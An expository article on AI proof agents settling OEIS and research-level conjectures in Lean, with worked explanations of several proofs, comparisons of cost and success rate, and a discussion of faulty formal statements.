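The total is at most 0.1 + 0.2 + 1/29, or about 0.334, which is well below 3/4.

For example, the first block could be the single number 10, since 1/10 is already 0.1. The second block uses the ten primes from 29 to 67. Its elements leave remainder −1 on division by 29, −2 on division by 31, −3 on division by 37, and so on. Shifting by k = 3 turns the first block into 13 and all later elements into multiples of 37, so the multiples of the shifted set have density at most 1/13 + 1/37, or about 0.10.

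Even the second block of this set is too large to write out. Its elements are about 3.5 × 10¹⁶ apart, so the number of elements needed for their reciprocals to sum to 0.1 has about 1.5 quadrillion digits.

The theorem remains true if 3/4 is replaced by any positive number ε. That is, there is a set with an infinite sum of reciprocals such that, for every shift of the set, the multiples of its elements have density less than ε. The proof is the same, except that a larger first prime, a factor larger than 10 and smaller sums for the blocks make all three bounds as small as needed.

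## Forty-four conjectures about integer sequences

The agent's other large test used conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. Someone who finds an unfamiliar list of numbers, such as 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, can look it up there to see where else it occurs. Each sequence has a label, and the labels now run past A386000. An entry gives the first terms, formulas, short programs, references and contributors' comments. Volunteer editors approve what goes in.

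Many of the comments are conjectures. Typically, a contributor computes some terms, notices a pattern and writes it down without a proof. For example, after checking the primes up to 499, Bala (2022) conjectured that certain terms of one sequence are multiples of p⁴ for every odd prime p except 7. In January 2026 Moritz Firsching, who co-wrote the AlphaProof Nexus paper, added a note that this is true. Such conjectures usually have good numerical evidence, but often nobody has tried very hard to prove them.

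### From 2,649 conjectures to 44

Tsoukalas and colleagues started with 2,649 open conjectures from the encyclopedia and had Gemini pick 500 that were non-trivial, interesting, not famous and good candidates for an automatic prover. A Lean upgrade broke 8 of the translated statements, so the agent tried the other 492. It settled 44 that passed a manual review, which checked that the Lean statement was correct and that nobody had proved the conjecture before.

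That is 9%, against 2.5% for the Erdős statements, but the rates are not comparable. The Erdős set contained every statement people had put into Lean, while Gemini chose the sequence conjectures partly because they looked suitable for a prover.

*OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a later study of the same 492 conjectures, reports that they concern 444 sequences and have 127 proposers. The number theorist Zhi-Wei Sun alone proposed 37% of them. For 47% of the conjectures, the sequence's entry lists no links or references.

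### Machine translation and test lemmas

An agent based on Gemini translated the sequence conjectures into Lean. This is much cheaper than having people do it, but it adds another step where a language model can make a mistake. As a safeguard, the prover first had to prove "test lemmas" showing that the formal definition produces the first few terms listed in the encyclopedia.

The sequence 1, 2, 5, 8, 15, ... counts the nonempty subsets of {1, ..., n} whose elements have a whole-number average. A translator could define it in Lean by requiring the size of a subset to divide its sum, but forget to exclude the empty set. The empty set has size 0 and sum 0, and in Lean 0 divides 0, so the definition would count one subset too many. The first term would be 2 instead of 1, and the test lemma for n = 1 would be impossible to prove.

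A wrong definition can still pass the tests if its first error comes after the terms tested. For example, chords joining n points on a circle divide it into at most 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31 regions for n = 1 to 6, so a definition by powers of 2 would pass the first five tests and fail only at the sixth. A more serious limitation is that the tests check the sequence, not the conjecture about it. Even if the sequence is defined correctly, the conjecture can have the wrong range of n, compare it with the wrong sequence, or use a concept in the wrong sense, as happened with Erdős problems 125 and 741.

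### A051293: subsets with a whole-number average

For n = 3, five subsets have a whole-number average: {1}, {2}, {3}, {1, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. The encyclopedia's entry, Layman's *Number of nonempty subsets of {1,2,3,...,n}* (1999), includes a conjecture by Benoit Cloitre about how fast the count $a_n$ grows:

$$
a_n=\frac{2^{n+1}}{n}\left(c_0+\frac{c_1}{n}+\cdots+\frac{c_5}{n^5}+o\!\left(\frac1{n^5}\right)\right).
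$$

The coefficients $c_0$ to $c_5$ are 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541. The last term is an error that becomes negligible compared with 1/n⁵ as n grows. For n = 20, the factor in front is about 104,858, and the six terms in the bracket raise this to about 111,124. The true count is 111,164.

Tsoukalas and colleagues date the conjecture to 2002 in one place and 2022 in another, and Adamczewski gives 2003. Cloitre's comment in the entry is dated 20 October 2002, so the conjecture was 23 years old when the agent proved it.

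The proof sorts the subsets by their size k. A subset of size k has a whole-number average exactly when k divides its sum. If the sums were spread evenly over the possible remainders, this would be true of one subset in k, and the total would be

$$
\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac1k\binom nk .
$$

For n = 3 this gives 3 + 3/2 + 1/3, or about 4.83, close to 5. The agent had to show that the deviation from an even spread is negligible for large n.

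It used roots of unity. Let ω be the complex number $e^{2\pi i/k}$, whose kth power is 1. For any whole number s,

$$
\frac1k\left(1+\omega^{s}+\omega^{2s}+\cdots+\omega^{(k-1)s}\right)=
\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } k \text{ divides } s,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}
$$

If k divides s, every term in the bracket is 1. Otherwise the terms are evenly spaced around a circle and add up to 0. We can replace s with the sum of a subset and add up the formula over all subsets of size k. The leading 1s then give the main term, $\frac1k\binom nk$, and the other powers of ω give the correction. For n = 3 and k = 2, ω is −1 and the three subset sums are 3, 4 and 5. The main term is 3/2 and the correction is (−1 + 1 − 1)/2 = −1/2, so the count is 1, for the subset {1, 3}.

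To bound the correction, the agent wrote each part of it as a coefficient of the polynomial

$$
(1+z\omega^{j})(1+z\omega^{2j})\cdots(1+z\omega^{nj}),
$$

where j is between 1 and k − 1. A coefficient can't be larger than the greatest size the polynomial reaches when z has size 1. The factors repeat after some number L of steps, where L is at least 2 and at most n. Each full round of L factors multiplies out to $1-(-z)^L$, which has size at most 2, although each single factor can already be that large. The whole product is therefore at most $2\cdot2^{n/2}$, and all the corrections together come to at most $2n\cdot2^{n/2}$. For n = 100, this is about a hundred-billionth of the main term.

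### Where 1, 1, 3, 13, 75 and 541 come from

A standard identity turns the main term into the sum of $(2^j-1)/j$ for j from 1 to n. The −1s contribute only about log n, so the sum of $2^j/j$ dominates. The agent took Cloitre's formula as given and checked that it grows at the right rate. The formula increases by $2^n/n$ from n − 1 to n, with an error of at most $100{,}000\cdot2^n/n^7$. These errors add up to less than the conjecture allows.

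This proves the formula without explaining it. One of the language models in Adamczewski's study later found a proof that derives the coefficients, by adding up the terms in reverse order. With j = n − i, the sum becomes

$$
\frac{2^n}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{2^i}\cdot\frac{1}{1-i/n}
=\frac{2^n}{n}\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\frac{1}{2^i}\left(1+\frac in+\frac{i^2}{n^2}+\frac{i^3}{n^3}+\cdots\right).
$$

As n grows, the sums of $i^k/2^i$ for k = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 approach 2, 2, 6, 26, 150 and 1,082, which are twice the corresponding coefficients. Each coefficient is also the number of ways to rank k competitors when ties are allowed.

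Cloitre conjectured that this pattern continues for any number of terms, and the reversed sum shows that it does. But the general formula, as typed in the entry, has the error term outside the bracket. There it would have to shrink to 0, while the actual error grows exponentially, so a word-for-word Lean translation would be false. The agent received the six-term version, which has the error term in the right place.

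The entry also already contained most of the proof. Its short programs compute $a_n$ from an exact formula, a sum over k. The largest part of each term is $2^k/k$, and the rest is at most about $2^{k/3}$. A proof starting from that formula would not have needed the roots of unity.

### A228143: an eighth root with whole-number coefficients

The other conjecture for which Tsoukalas and colleagues give a readable proof concerns the Apéry numbers, which MathWorld's *Apéry Number* lists as 1, 5, 73, 1445, 33001 and so on. Roger Apéry used them to prove that the sum of 1/n³ over all positive whole numbers is irrational. If we write $s_m$ for these numbers, starting with $s_0$, we can put them into a square table whose entry in row i and column j is $s_{i+j}$, and take its determinant. With rows and columns numbered from 0 to n, the determinants $a_n$ begin

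$$
a_0=1,\qquad a_1=\begin{vmatrix}1&5\\5&73\end{vmatrix}=73-25=48,\qquad a_2=161{,}856.
$$

The determinants can be used as the coefficients of a power series, $A(x)=1+48x+161856x^2+\cdots$. In the comments to OEIS's *Determinant of the (n+1) X (n+1) Hankel-type matrix*, Peter Bala conjectured in 2018 that the eighth root of A(x/3), which begins 1 + 2x + 2234x², has only whole-number coefficients. Bala had checked this up to x³⁰. The conjecture is surprising because the eighth root of a series with whole-number coefficients usually has some fractional coefficients. For example, the eighth root of 1 + x begins 1 + x/8.

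The agent first proved that $a_n$ is a multiple of 16·3ⁿ for every n ≥ 1. The Apéry numbers alternately leave remainders 1 and 2 when divided by 3, and always leave remainder 1 when divided by 4. Adding one row of a table to another, or subtracting it, does not change the determinant. In the table for $a_1$, adding the top row to the bottom one gives 6 and 78, both multiples of 3, while subtracting it gives 4 and 68, both multiples of 4. In general, these row operations can turn n rows into multiples of 3, or into multiples of 4, so both 3ⁿ and 4ⁿ divide $a_n$. For n ≥ 2, 4ⁿ is a multiple of 16, and for n = 1 the determinant is 48, which is 16·3.

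It follows that A(x/3) = 1 + 16Y, where Y is a series with whole-number coefficients and no constant term. The agent looked for an eighth root of the form 1 + 2X. Expanding the eighth power gives

$$
(1+2X)^8=1+16\left(X+7X^2+28X^3+\cdots+16X^8\right),
$$

so X has to satisfy X + 7X² + 28X³ + ... = Y. This can be solved one coefficient at a time without dividing by anything. Since Y begins x + 1124x², X begins with x, whose square contributes 7x². The next coefficient of X is therefore 1124 − 7 = 1117, and doubling it gives the 2234 in Bala's root.

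Much of this was also known. Zhu and Sun (2016), in *Hankel-Type Determinants for Some Combinatorial Sequences*, had proved that 24ⁿ divides $a_n$, which is stronger than the agent's result for n ≥ 2. Bala's conjecture then needed only the value $a_1$ = 48 and the argument about eighth roots, which works for any series of the form 1 + 16Y.

Tsoukalas and colleagues say that probably neither conjecture had received much attention. They value such proofs for confirming what an expert has guessed, since much of the work on A051293 went into finding the formula. That seems a fair description of both results, which show that "previously unproven" can mean that nobody had combined two already available facts.

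### OEIS Open: simpler agents on the same conjectures

Adamczewski, of the research group Epoch AI, published *OEIS Open* in August 2026. The study reused the 492 Lean statements to test how well ordinary language models do without AlphaProof or an evolutionary search. Each model worked in a simple loop with a command line, a text editor and a tool that showed how much time and money it had left. It could use Lean, Python and the algebra program SageMath, but not the internet. To settle a conjecture, it had to prove either the statement or its negation, and the proof had to pass SafeVerify, which ran on a separate system that the model could not tamper with.

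Each of the 492 conjectures had a $50 spending limit. Adamczewski also picked 100 of them at random for runs with a $200 limit.

| System | Conjectures tried | Limit for each | Settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | 492 | not stated | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 492 | $50 | 22% |
| GPT-5.5 | 492 | $50 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 492 | $50 | 30% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100 | $200 | 29% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100 | $200 | 43% |
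| Claude Fable 5 | 100 | $200 | 44% |

Claude Opus 4.8 settled 147 conjectures, more than three times as many as AlphaProof Nexus did. Spending ten times as much raised the share settled by about ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference, and neither did a more elaborate agent that could delegate work and keep a to-do list.

Adamczewski takes the results as evidence for giving a model simple tools and letting it decide how to use them. The comparison with AlphaProof Nexus is weak support for this, because the models also differed. GPT-5.5 came out two months after Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Opus 4.8 came out three months after it. The 44 statements had passed a manual review, but Adamczewski did no further checking, so some of the other statements that Claude Opus 4.8 settled may be faulty translations.

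Python and SageMath probably also helped, especially with finding counterexamples. Zhi-Wei Sun had conjectured that every whole number above 1 is the sum of two squares and two numbers from the list 1, 3, 10, 35, 126, ... (the binomial coefficients $\binom{2c+1}{c}$). The conjecture fails for 800,322,180. Only 16 numbers on the list are small enough to use, which gives 136 pairs, and subtracting the sum of any pair from 800,322,180 leaves a number that is not a sum of two squares. Checking this is easy, but finding the number takes a large search, and Gemini had no tool for that in AlphaProof Nexus. The run that disproved the conjecture cost $7.

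Some of the proofs were much harder. In 2025 Aspen Meissner conjectured that if we divide 1², 2², ..., n² by n and add up the remainders, the total is at most (n² − 1)/2. The accepted proof compares this total with the total for −1², −2², ..., −n². The two totals add up to at most n(n − 1), so it is enough to show that the first is never larger than the second. That step required Gauss sums and Dirichlet L-series, which are standard but fairly advanced tools in number theory, and the run cost $86.

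### What the successes cost

In the $50 runs, a settled conjecture cost an average of $6 with GPT-5.5, $9 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and $10 with Claude Opus 4.8. The AlphaProof Nexus team told Adamczewski that their own average was roughly $10 and that the hardest few cost up to about $50. The Erdős proofs cost a few hundred dollars each.

These averages leave out the failures. Claude Opus 4.8 failed on 345 conjectures, and most of the failed runs used their entire budget. If all of them had used the full $50, the failures would have cost about $17,000, raising the cost per settled conjecture from $10 to nearly $130.

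### Errors in the statements

Adamczewski (2026) announced the results in *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures*, a post to a mailing list for contributors to the encyclopedia, who found two faulty statements within hours. Antti Karttunen pointed out that the disproof of a conjecture about A379240 was wrong because A376418 had been confused with another sequence in the Lean version. D. S. McNeil found a conjecture about positive whole numbers that a model had "disproved" with n = 0. The program that wrote the readable summary of that proof had flagged the problem.

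Two of the accepted proofs summarized in Adamczewski's paper are for formal statements that left nothing to prove. One conjecture, by Scott Shannon and Neil Sloane, gives the largest number of regions into which n pentagrams can divide the plane. The Lean version replaces each arrangement of pentagrams with an arbitrary number and defines the number of regions as the smaller of that number and the conjectured maximum, so the maximum is correct by definition. The other conjecture is that A145062 matches a sequence in a published figure, up to a shift, but the translator had defined that sequence as a copy of A145062. Test lemmas could not catch either mistake because the first terms were right.

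Nobody knows how many such cases there are. Faulty statements tend to be cheap to settle, so Adamczewski told the mailing list to be sceptical of anything settled for less than $5 and thought that most of the more expensive results were probably sound. This rule is useful but misses some cases. The pentagram proof cost $10, and the cheapest run on A379240 listed in the paper cost $6.

A second proof checker, Comparator, rejected Claude Opus 4.8's solutions to five conjectures whose Lean versions had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs on which SafeVerify had run out of resources. Together, these changes lower the total from 147 to 144.

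## A fifteen-year-old question about Hilbert functions

The Erdős problems and sequence conjectures came from large collections that the agent worked through. Mathematicians also gave it questions from their own fields. One, from algebraic geometry, is about counting the divisors of monomials. A monomial is a product of powers of variables, such as x²yz, and its degree is the sum of the exponents, here 4.

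Given two different monomials of the same degree in the variables x, y and z, one can count the monomials of each degree that divide at least one of them. The question was whether the resulting list of counts is always log-concave, meaning that the square of each count is at least the product of its two neighbours, and the agent proved that it is.

For xyz and x²y, the divisors are:

| Degree | Divisors | Count |
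|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | x, y, z | 3 |
| 2 | x², xy, xz, yz | 4 |
| 3 | xyz, x²y | 2 |

The list 1, 3, 4, 2 is log-concave because 3² = 9 is at least 1 × 4, and 4² = 16 is at least 3 × 2. A log-concave list of positive numbers is unimodal, meaning it never rises after falling. But a unimodal list need not be log-concave. The list 1, 3, 10 only rises, but 3² is less than 1 × 10.

### Pure O-sequences

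Mathematicians call such a list a pure O-sequence. Its codimension is the number of variables, and its type is the number of starting monomials. In these terms, the agent proved that every pure O-sequence of codimension 3 and type 2 is log-concave.

The table corresponds to an algebra, formed from the polynomials in x, y and z by setting every monomial outside the table to zero. In the example, this means setting y², z², x³ and x²z to zero, along with all their multiples. The ten monomials in the table are a basis for the resulting algebra. The Hilbert function gives the algebra's dimension in each degree, which here is 1, 3, 4, 2.

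Richard Stanley introduced these sequences in 1977. Boij, Migliore and colleagues (2010), in *On the shape of a pure O-sequence*, describe a full classification as probably hopeless. One reason is that it would determine the orders for which a finite projective plane exists, a famous open problem about arrangements of points and lines. The sequences can even fail to be unimodal, as in Stanley's first example, 1, 505, 2065, 3395, 3325, 3493, which dips just before the end. Researchers have therefore looked for restrictions on the codimension and type that force the sequence to behave well.

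### The second monomial as a shifted copy

The proof begins by separating the divisors of the first monomial from the new ones that the second monomial adds. The divisors of xyz alone give 1, 3, 3, 1. The monomial x²y adds only x² and x²y, because its other divisors already divide xyz. If we take x² out of both, we get 1 and y, which are exactly the divisors of y. So the new divisors have the counts 1, 1 of the smaller monomial y, moved up by two degrees:

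$$
(1,3,3,1)+(0,0,1,1)=(1,3,4,2).
$$

This always works. Two different monomials of the same degree can be labelled so that the second has a larger exponent than the first in exactly one variable, say x. Write them as

$$
M=x^a y^b z^c,\qquad M'=x^{a'}y^{b'}z^{c'},\qquad a'>a,\quad b'\le b,\quad c'\le c.
$$

A divisor of M′ is new exactly when its exponent of x is at least a + 1. Taking out $x^{a+1}$ leaves a divisor of the smaller monomial

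$$
R=x^{a'-a-1}y^{b'}z^{c'}.
$$

Let f(t) be the number of divisors of M of degree t and g(t) the number of new ones. Then g is the divisor count of R, shifted up by a + 1 degrees, and the total is H = f + g.

Tsoukalas and colleagues call this reformulation nontrivial, but Boij and colleagues had already published the same decomposition in their study of type 2.

### Second differences

The second difference of H at t is H(t) − 2H(t − 1) + H(t − 2), where counts in negative degrees are 0. It measures how much the step from one count to the next has changed, and we write it $\Delta^2H(t)$. Rearranging terms gives the identity

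$$
H(d)^2-H(d-1)H(d+1)=\bigl(H(d)-H(d-1)\bigr)^2-H(d-1)\,\Delta^2H(d+1).
$$

The left-hand side must be at least 0 for H to be log-concave at d. If the second difference is zero or negative, the right-hand side is at least 0. This covers the sequence 1, 3, 4, 2, whose second differences at degrees 2 and 3 are −1 and −3. The proof must still show that, whenever the second difference is positive, the step from H(d − 1) to H(d) is large enough to keep the right-hand side at least 0.

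For a single monomial, the second difference is never more than 1. Without limits on the exponents, the number of monomials of each degree would be 1, 3, 6, 10 and so on, the triangular numbers, whose second difference is always 1. Limiting the exponent of x to a removes a copy of this sequence starting at degree a + 1, so the second difference drops by 1 there. The limits on y and z do the same at b + 1 and c + 1. Together, the three limits remove some monomials twice, and putting them back raises the second difference by 1 at a + b + 2, a + c + 2 and b + c + 2. A final correction lowers it by 1 at a + b + c + 3. Each rise comes after the drops it corrects, so the second difference never goes above 1.

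It equals 1 only in two stretches. In the first, before the first drop, every monomial of the given degree is a divisor, and the counts increase through the triangular numbers. In the second, after all three rises, the counts decrease through the same numbers, because each divisor is paired with the monomial that multiplies it to give M. When the divisor's degree is close to that of M, every monomial of the remaining degree can be that partner.

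For a larger example, take M = x²y⁴z³ and M′ = x⁵y²z². Then R = x²y²z² and the shift is 3.

| Degree | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 17 | 16 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| Second difference of f | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
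| Second difference of g | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Second difference of H | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −3 | −2 | 2 |

Since f and g each contribute at most 1, the second difference of H is at most 2. It is positive at d + 1 in three cases:

- Case A: f contributes 1 and g contributes 0.
- Case B: f contributes 0 and g contributes 1.
- Case C: both contribute 1.

The identity requires (H(d) − H(d − 1))² to be at least H(d − 1) in cases A and B, and at least 2H(d − 1) in case C. In the table, case A occurs at degree 2, case B at degree 3 and case C at degree 9. Degrees 4 to 8 need no further argument.

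### Case C in full

Let e be the degree of M and M′, and suppose that f and g both have second difference 1 at d + 1 for some d between 1 and e − 1. Then f and g are each in their opening or closing stretch.

First, f must be in its closing stretch. The new divisors start at degree a + 1, so d + 1 is at least a + 1. But the opening stretch of f ends at degree a or earlier, because f has a drop at a + 1. The closing stretch begins only after all three rises, so d + 1 is at least a + b + 2.

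Next, g must also be in its closing stretch. The opening stretch of g ends no later than the shift plus the exponent of y in R, which is a + 1 + b′. Since b′ is at most b, this sum is at most a + b + 1, which is less than d + 1.

So both counts are running down the triangle numbers. They also do so in step, because R has degree e − a − 1 and its shift is a + 1, which means that g ends at degree e, just as f does. With k = e − d, the three counts we need are twice consecutive triangle numbers:

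$$
\begin{aligned}
H(d-1)&=(k+2)(k+3),\\
H(d)&=(k+1)(k+2),\\
H(d+1)&=k(k+1).
\end{aligned}
$$

The step from H(d − 1) to H(d) is −2(k + 2), and its square, 4(k + 2)², has to be at least 2(k + 2)(k + 3). Dividing both sides by 2(k + 2) reduces this to 2k + 4 ≥ k + 3, which is true for every k ≥ 1. This completes case C.

In the table, k = 1 and the three counts are 12, 6 and 2. The step is −6, and its square, 36, is at least 2 × 12 = 24.

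### Cases A and B

These cases each split in two, depending on whether the count that contributes 1 is in its opening or its closing stretch. The closing halves have a short common argument. Suppose f is the count in its closing stretch, and put n = k + 2. Then f(d − 1) is the triangle number n(n + 1)/2, and f falls by n at the next step. The inequalities that define the closing stretch also put g past its midpoint, so g is level or falling, say by δ ≥ 0. Moreover, g(d) is at most n(n − 1)/2, the number of all monomials of degree k. Two consecutive triangle numbers add up to a square, so

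$$
H(d-1)\le \frac{n(n+1)}2+\frac{n(n-1)}2+\delta=n^2+\delta\le(n+\delta)^2 .
$$

The last expression is the square of the step in H, which is what we needed. The same argument works with f and g exchanged.

In the first half of case A, the second monomial has not yet added anything, so H(d − 1) is d(d + 1)/2, the step is d + 1, and the inequality is immediate. The first half of case B takes longer because g runs through the triangular numbers while f grows by exactly a + 1, and the proof has to use this growth rate to bound f.

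The full proof is about six pages long in prose. It uses only triples of exponents. This suits Lean, whose library is stronger in combinatorics than in algebraic geometry.

### Which case was open

The first paper to study log-concavity for these Hilbert functions was Iarrobino's *Log-concave Gorenstein sequences* (2022), which took up a question from Chris McDaniel. A few months later, Zanello (2022), in *Log-concavity of level Hilbert functions and pure O-sequences*, sorted pure O-sequences by codimension and type. The paper appeared in a journal in 2024. Together, the two papers left this picture:

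| Codimension | Type | Always log-concave? |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 1 | Yes |
| 2 | Any | Yes |
| 3 | 2 | Open |
| 3 | 3 | Open |
| 3 | 4 | No |
| r ≥ 4 | 2 to r + 1 | No |

Zanello called codimension 3 and type 2 perhaps the main open case and asked about it at the end of the paper. The agent's theorem answers that question but leaves type 3 open.

The counterexamples are often very close calls. In codimension 3 and type 4, Zanello used four monomials of degree e ≥ 12:

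$$
x^4y^4z^{e-8},\qquad x^{e-2}yz,\qquad xy^{e-2}z,\qquad xyz^{e-2}.
$$

Their sequence ends in 27, 22, 18, 12, 4, which breaks log-concavity because 27 × 18 = 486 is just above 22² = 484. The first monomial contributes the triangle numbers 15, 10 and 6 to the first three of these counts, and the other three monomials add 4 each, for a total of 12. Adding the same number to three consecutive triangle numbers breaks log-concavity when that number exceeds the middle one, and 12 is more than 10. With only two monomials in three variables, the bound on g(d) in the proof prevents this. With a fourth variable (codimension 4), the second monomial can contribute more. Two monomials of degree 42 or more can then produce the counts 245, 230 and 216, which fail because 245 × 216 = 52,920 is more than 230² = 52,900. A computer search through small degrees could easily have missed such examples, so a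 proof was useful even if every small case had worked.

The problem seems to be younger than Tsoukalas and colleagues suggest when they call it a well-known open question of approximately fifteen years. Boij and colleagues posted their study in March 2010 and published it as a memoir in 2012. They proved that sequences of codimension 3 and type 2 are unimodal, but their closing list of open problems does not include the question of whether these sequences are also log-concave. Zanello, one of the memoir's five authors, later wrote that log-concavity had received little attention before Iarrobino's work. The explicit question was therefore about three and a half years old when the agent's proof appeared, and fifteen years is closer to the age of the memoir.

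Zanello pointed out that part of the answer was also already known, since earlier theorems imply log-concavity throughout the first half of every pure O-sequence of codimension 3. The opening halves of cases A and B fall within that range, because d + 1 is at most e/3 in case A and at most e/2 in case B. A proof that cited the earlier theorems would need only case C and the short argument for the closing halves. Even so, specialists had not managed to prove the second half, and Zanello had written about pure O-sequences for more than a decade.

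The theorem also gives a new proof that these sequences are unimodal. The memoir's proof relied on the weak Lefschetz property, a statement about multiplication in the corresponding algebra, while the new one only requires counting divisors.

A broader version of the question replaces the two monomials with any two homogeneous polynomials of the same degree, and their divisors with their partial derivatives. The derivatives of a monomial are its divisors, up to constant factors. The count in each degree becomes the dimension of the space spanned by the derivatives of that degree. Zanello also left log-concavity open for this version in three variables, where even unimodality was unknown. The agent's proof does not obviously extend to this version, because general polynomials do not split into a count and a shifted copy.

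### Eight problems and Gergely Bérczi

This question was one of eight algebraic geometry problems that Tsoukalas and colleagues gave to the full-featured agent. The set ranged from textbook-style exercises to research questions on Hilbert functions. Four of the eight were open, and the agent solved two of those. Four hand-picked problems are too few to compare this rate with the 9 of 353 solved among the Erdős problems. The paper gives a prose proof for only one of the two solved problems, the log-concavity theorem.

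Gergely Bérczi, an associate professor at Aarhus University in Denmark, was the first research mathematician to use AlphaProof Nexus. He is one of five co-authors credited in the paper with finding problems and validating the solutions, and one of six who wrote the prose proofs, partly from drafts the agent had generated.

Log-concavity is also a theme of his research. Bérczi (2026) and a co-author study it in formulas for Chern classes, which are numerical invariants of families of vector spaces. According to Aarhus University's *Aarhus mathematician co-authors Google DeepMind breakthrough on machine-verified proofs of open problems*, he was an early tester of a second Google DeepMind system, AI Co-Mathematician, which works in ordinary mathematical language. He used it on conjectures about positivity and log-concavity. He also helped develop ProofCouncil, another AI system for mathematical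 research. It solved six of ten unpublished research problems in a blind-refereed test whose results came out in June 2026.

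## A faster convergence rate in min-max optimization

In convex optimization, the agent chose the parameters of an algorithm called anchored gradient descent-ascent and proved how fast it converges with them. The algorithm is for min-max problems, in which one player chooses x to minimize a function f(x, y) and another chooses y to maximize it. A solution is a saddle point, where neither player can do better by changing only their own choice. Such problems come up in game theory and in training generative adversarial networks, pairs of neural networks in which one produces fake data and the other learns to detect it.

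### Why the simplest method spirals outward

Take f(x, y) = xy, whose saddle point is (0, 0). In gradient descent-ascent, both players move at the same time, x down its slope and y up its slope:

$$
x_{t+1}=x_t-\alpha y_t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+\alpha x_t .
$$

With step size α = 0.5, a start at (1, 0) leads to (1, 0.5), then (0.75, 1), then (0.25, 1.375). The squared distance from the solution grows from 1 to 1.25, then 1.56, then 1.95. Each step is at right angles to the line from the current point to the solution, so it multiplies the squared distance by 1 + α². With smaller steps, the points still spiral outward, but more slowly.

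### Pulling back towards the start

Ryu, Yuan and Yin (2019), in *ODE Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Methods with Optimism and Anchoring*, proposed adding an anchor. Write z for the pair (x, y) and G(z) for the pair (∂f/∂x, −∂f/∂y). The rule is

$$
z_{t+1}=z_t-\alpha_t\,G(z_t)+\beta_t\,(z_0-z_t).
$$

The first two terms are the plain method. The third moves the point a fraction $\beta_t$ of the way back to the starting point $z_0$.

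In *Accelerated and Stable Convergence with Anchored Generalized Optimistic Method*, Sohrabi, You and colleagues (2026) explain why it helps to pull towards the starting point, even though that point is usually not the solution. An anchored step is the same as a plain step on a slightly different problem, in which each player is also penalized for being far from the start. The penalty adds the curvature that xy lacks, and this curvature draws the points inward. As the penalty shrinks, the solution of the altered problem approaches the solution of the original problem.

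Ryu and colleagues measured progress by $\|G(z_t)\|^2$, the squared length of the gradient after t steps. It is 0 exactly at a saddle point, and for f = xy it equals x² + y². Their bound applies to the last point the method reaches. Many older results cover only the average of the points visited, which can converge even when the points themselves keep circling.

In their method, the steps shrink like $1/t^p$ and the pull shrinks like $1/t$, where p is strictly between 1/2 and 1. They proved that the squared norm of the gradient is at most a constant times $1/t^{2-2p}$. For p = 0.6, this rate is $1/t^{0.8}$. The exponent approaches 1 as p approaches 1/2 but does not reach it, so their result left open whether the method could achieve a rate of $1/t$.

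### The borderline schedule

A smaller p means larger steps, which have two opposing effects. After many steps, the gradient step and the pull nearly cancel, so the length of the gradient is roughly $\beta_t/\alpha_t$ times the distance to the start. Larger steps make this ratio smaller. But they also strengthen the outward spiral, which adds a share of about $1/t^{2p}$ to the squared distance at each step, while the pull removes a share of order 1/t. If p is greater than 1/2, the pull eventually outweighs the spiral. If p is less than 1/2, the spiral is stronger, and Ryu and colleagues saw the method diverge in simple tests. At p = 1/2 the two are of the same order, so the outcome depends on the constants.

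Tsoukalas and colleagues left the schedule of steps and pulls as an editable value in the Lean file, so the full-featured agent searched for a schedule and a proof at the same time. A useless schedule could not have slipped through here. If all the steps were zero, for instance, the point would never move and the claimed bound would be false. The agent settled on

$$
\beta_t=\frac{\gamma}{t+\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha_t=\frac1L\,(t+\gamma)^{-1/2},
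$$

where γ can be any number from 2 upwards and L limits how fast the gradient can change: between two points, G changes by at most L times the distance between them. This is the case p = 1/2, with constants that keep the pull stronger than the spiral. With γ = 2, the spiral adds at most a share of about 1/t to the squared distance, and the pull removes about 4/t.

For f = xy, where L = 1, the same step sizes with and without the anchor give:

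| Steps | Without anchor | Squared gradient | With anchor | Squared gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1 | (1, 0.71) | 1.5 | (1, 0.71) | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0.59, 1.28) | 2 | (0.59, 0.81) | 1.01 |
| 3 | (−0.05, 1.58) | 2.5 | (0.39, 0.70) | 0.64 |
| 4 | (−0.76, 1.56) | 3 | (0.32, 0.60) | 0.46 |

After 100 steps, the squared gradient is 51 without the anchor and about 0.04 with it.

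*An Improved Last-Iterate Convergence Rate for Anchored Gradient Descent Ascent* (Surina, Suggala and colleagues, April 2026) gives a prose version of the Lean proof and came out before the main paper. It states the result as an O(1/t) rate, meaning that after t steps the squared length of the gradient at the last point is at most C/t, for some constant C. The length itself shrinks like 1/√t. The theorem assumes that f is convex in x and concave in y, that its gradient satisfies the limit L, that a saddle point exists, that gradients are exact, and that x and y are unconstrained. Neural networks generally violate the convex-concave assumption, so the theorem does not directly cover the training problems that motivated this research.

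The schedule can't do better than 1/t. For f = xy with γ = 2, the squared gradient approaches 4/t.

### The proof

The agent's proof works directly with the move $d_t=z_{t+1}-z_t$ made at each step t. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Anchored Gradient Descent* (Cai and Zheng, 2026) follows the same three stages, and the outline below uses its constants. Let H be the distance from the start to a saddle point.

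The first stage is a proof by induction that the points' squared distance from the saddle point is always at most 12H². Their distance from the start is therefore at most D = (√12 + 1)H, or about 4.5H. In Cai and Zheng's version, the condition γ ≥ 2 comes from this induction.

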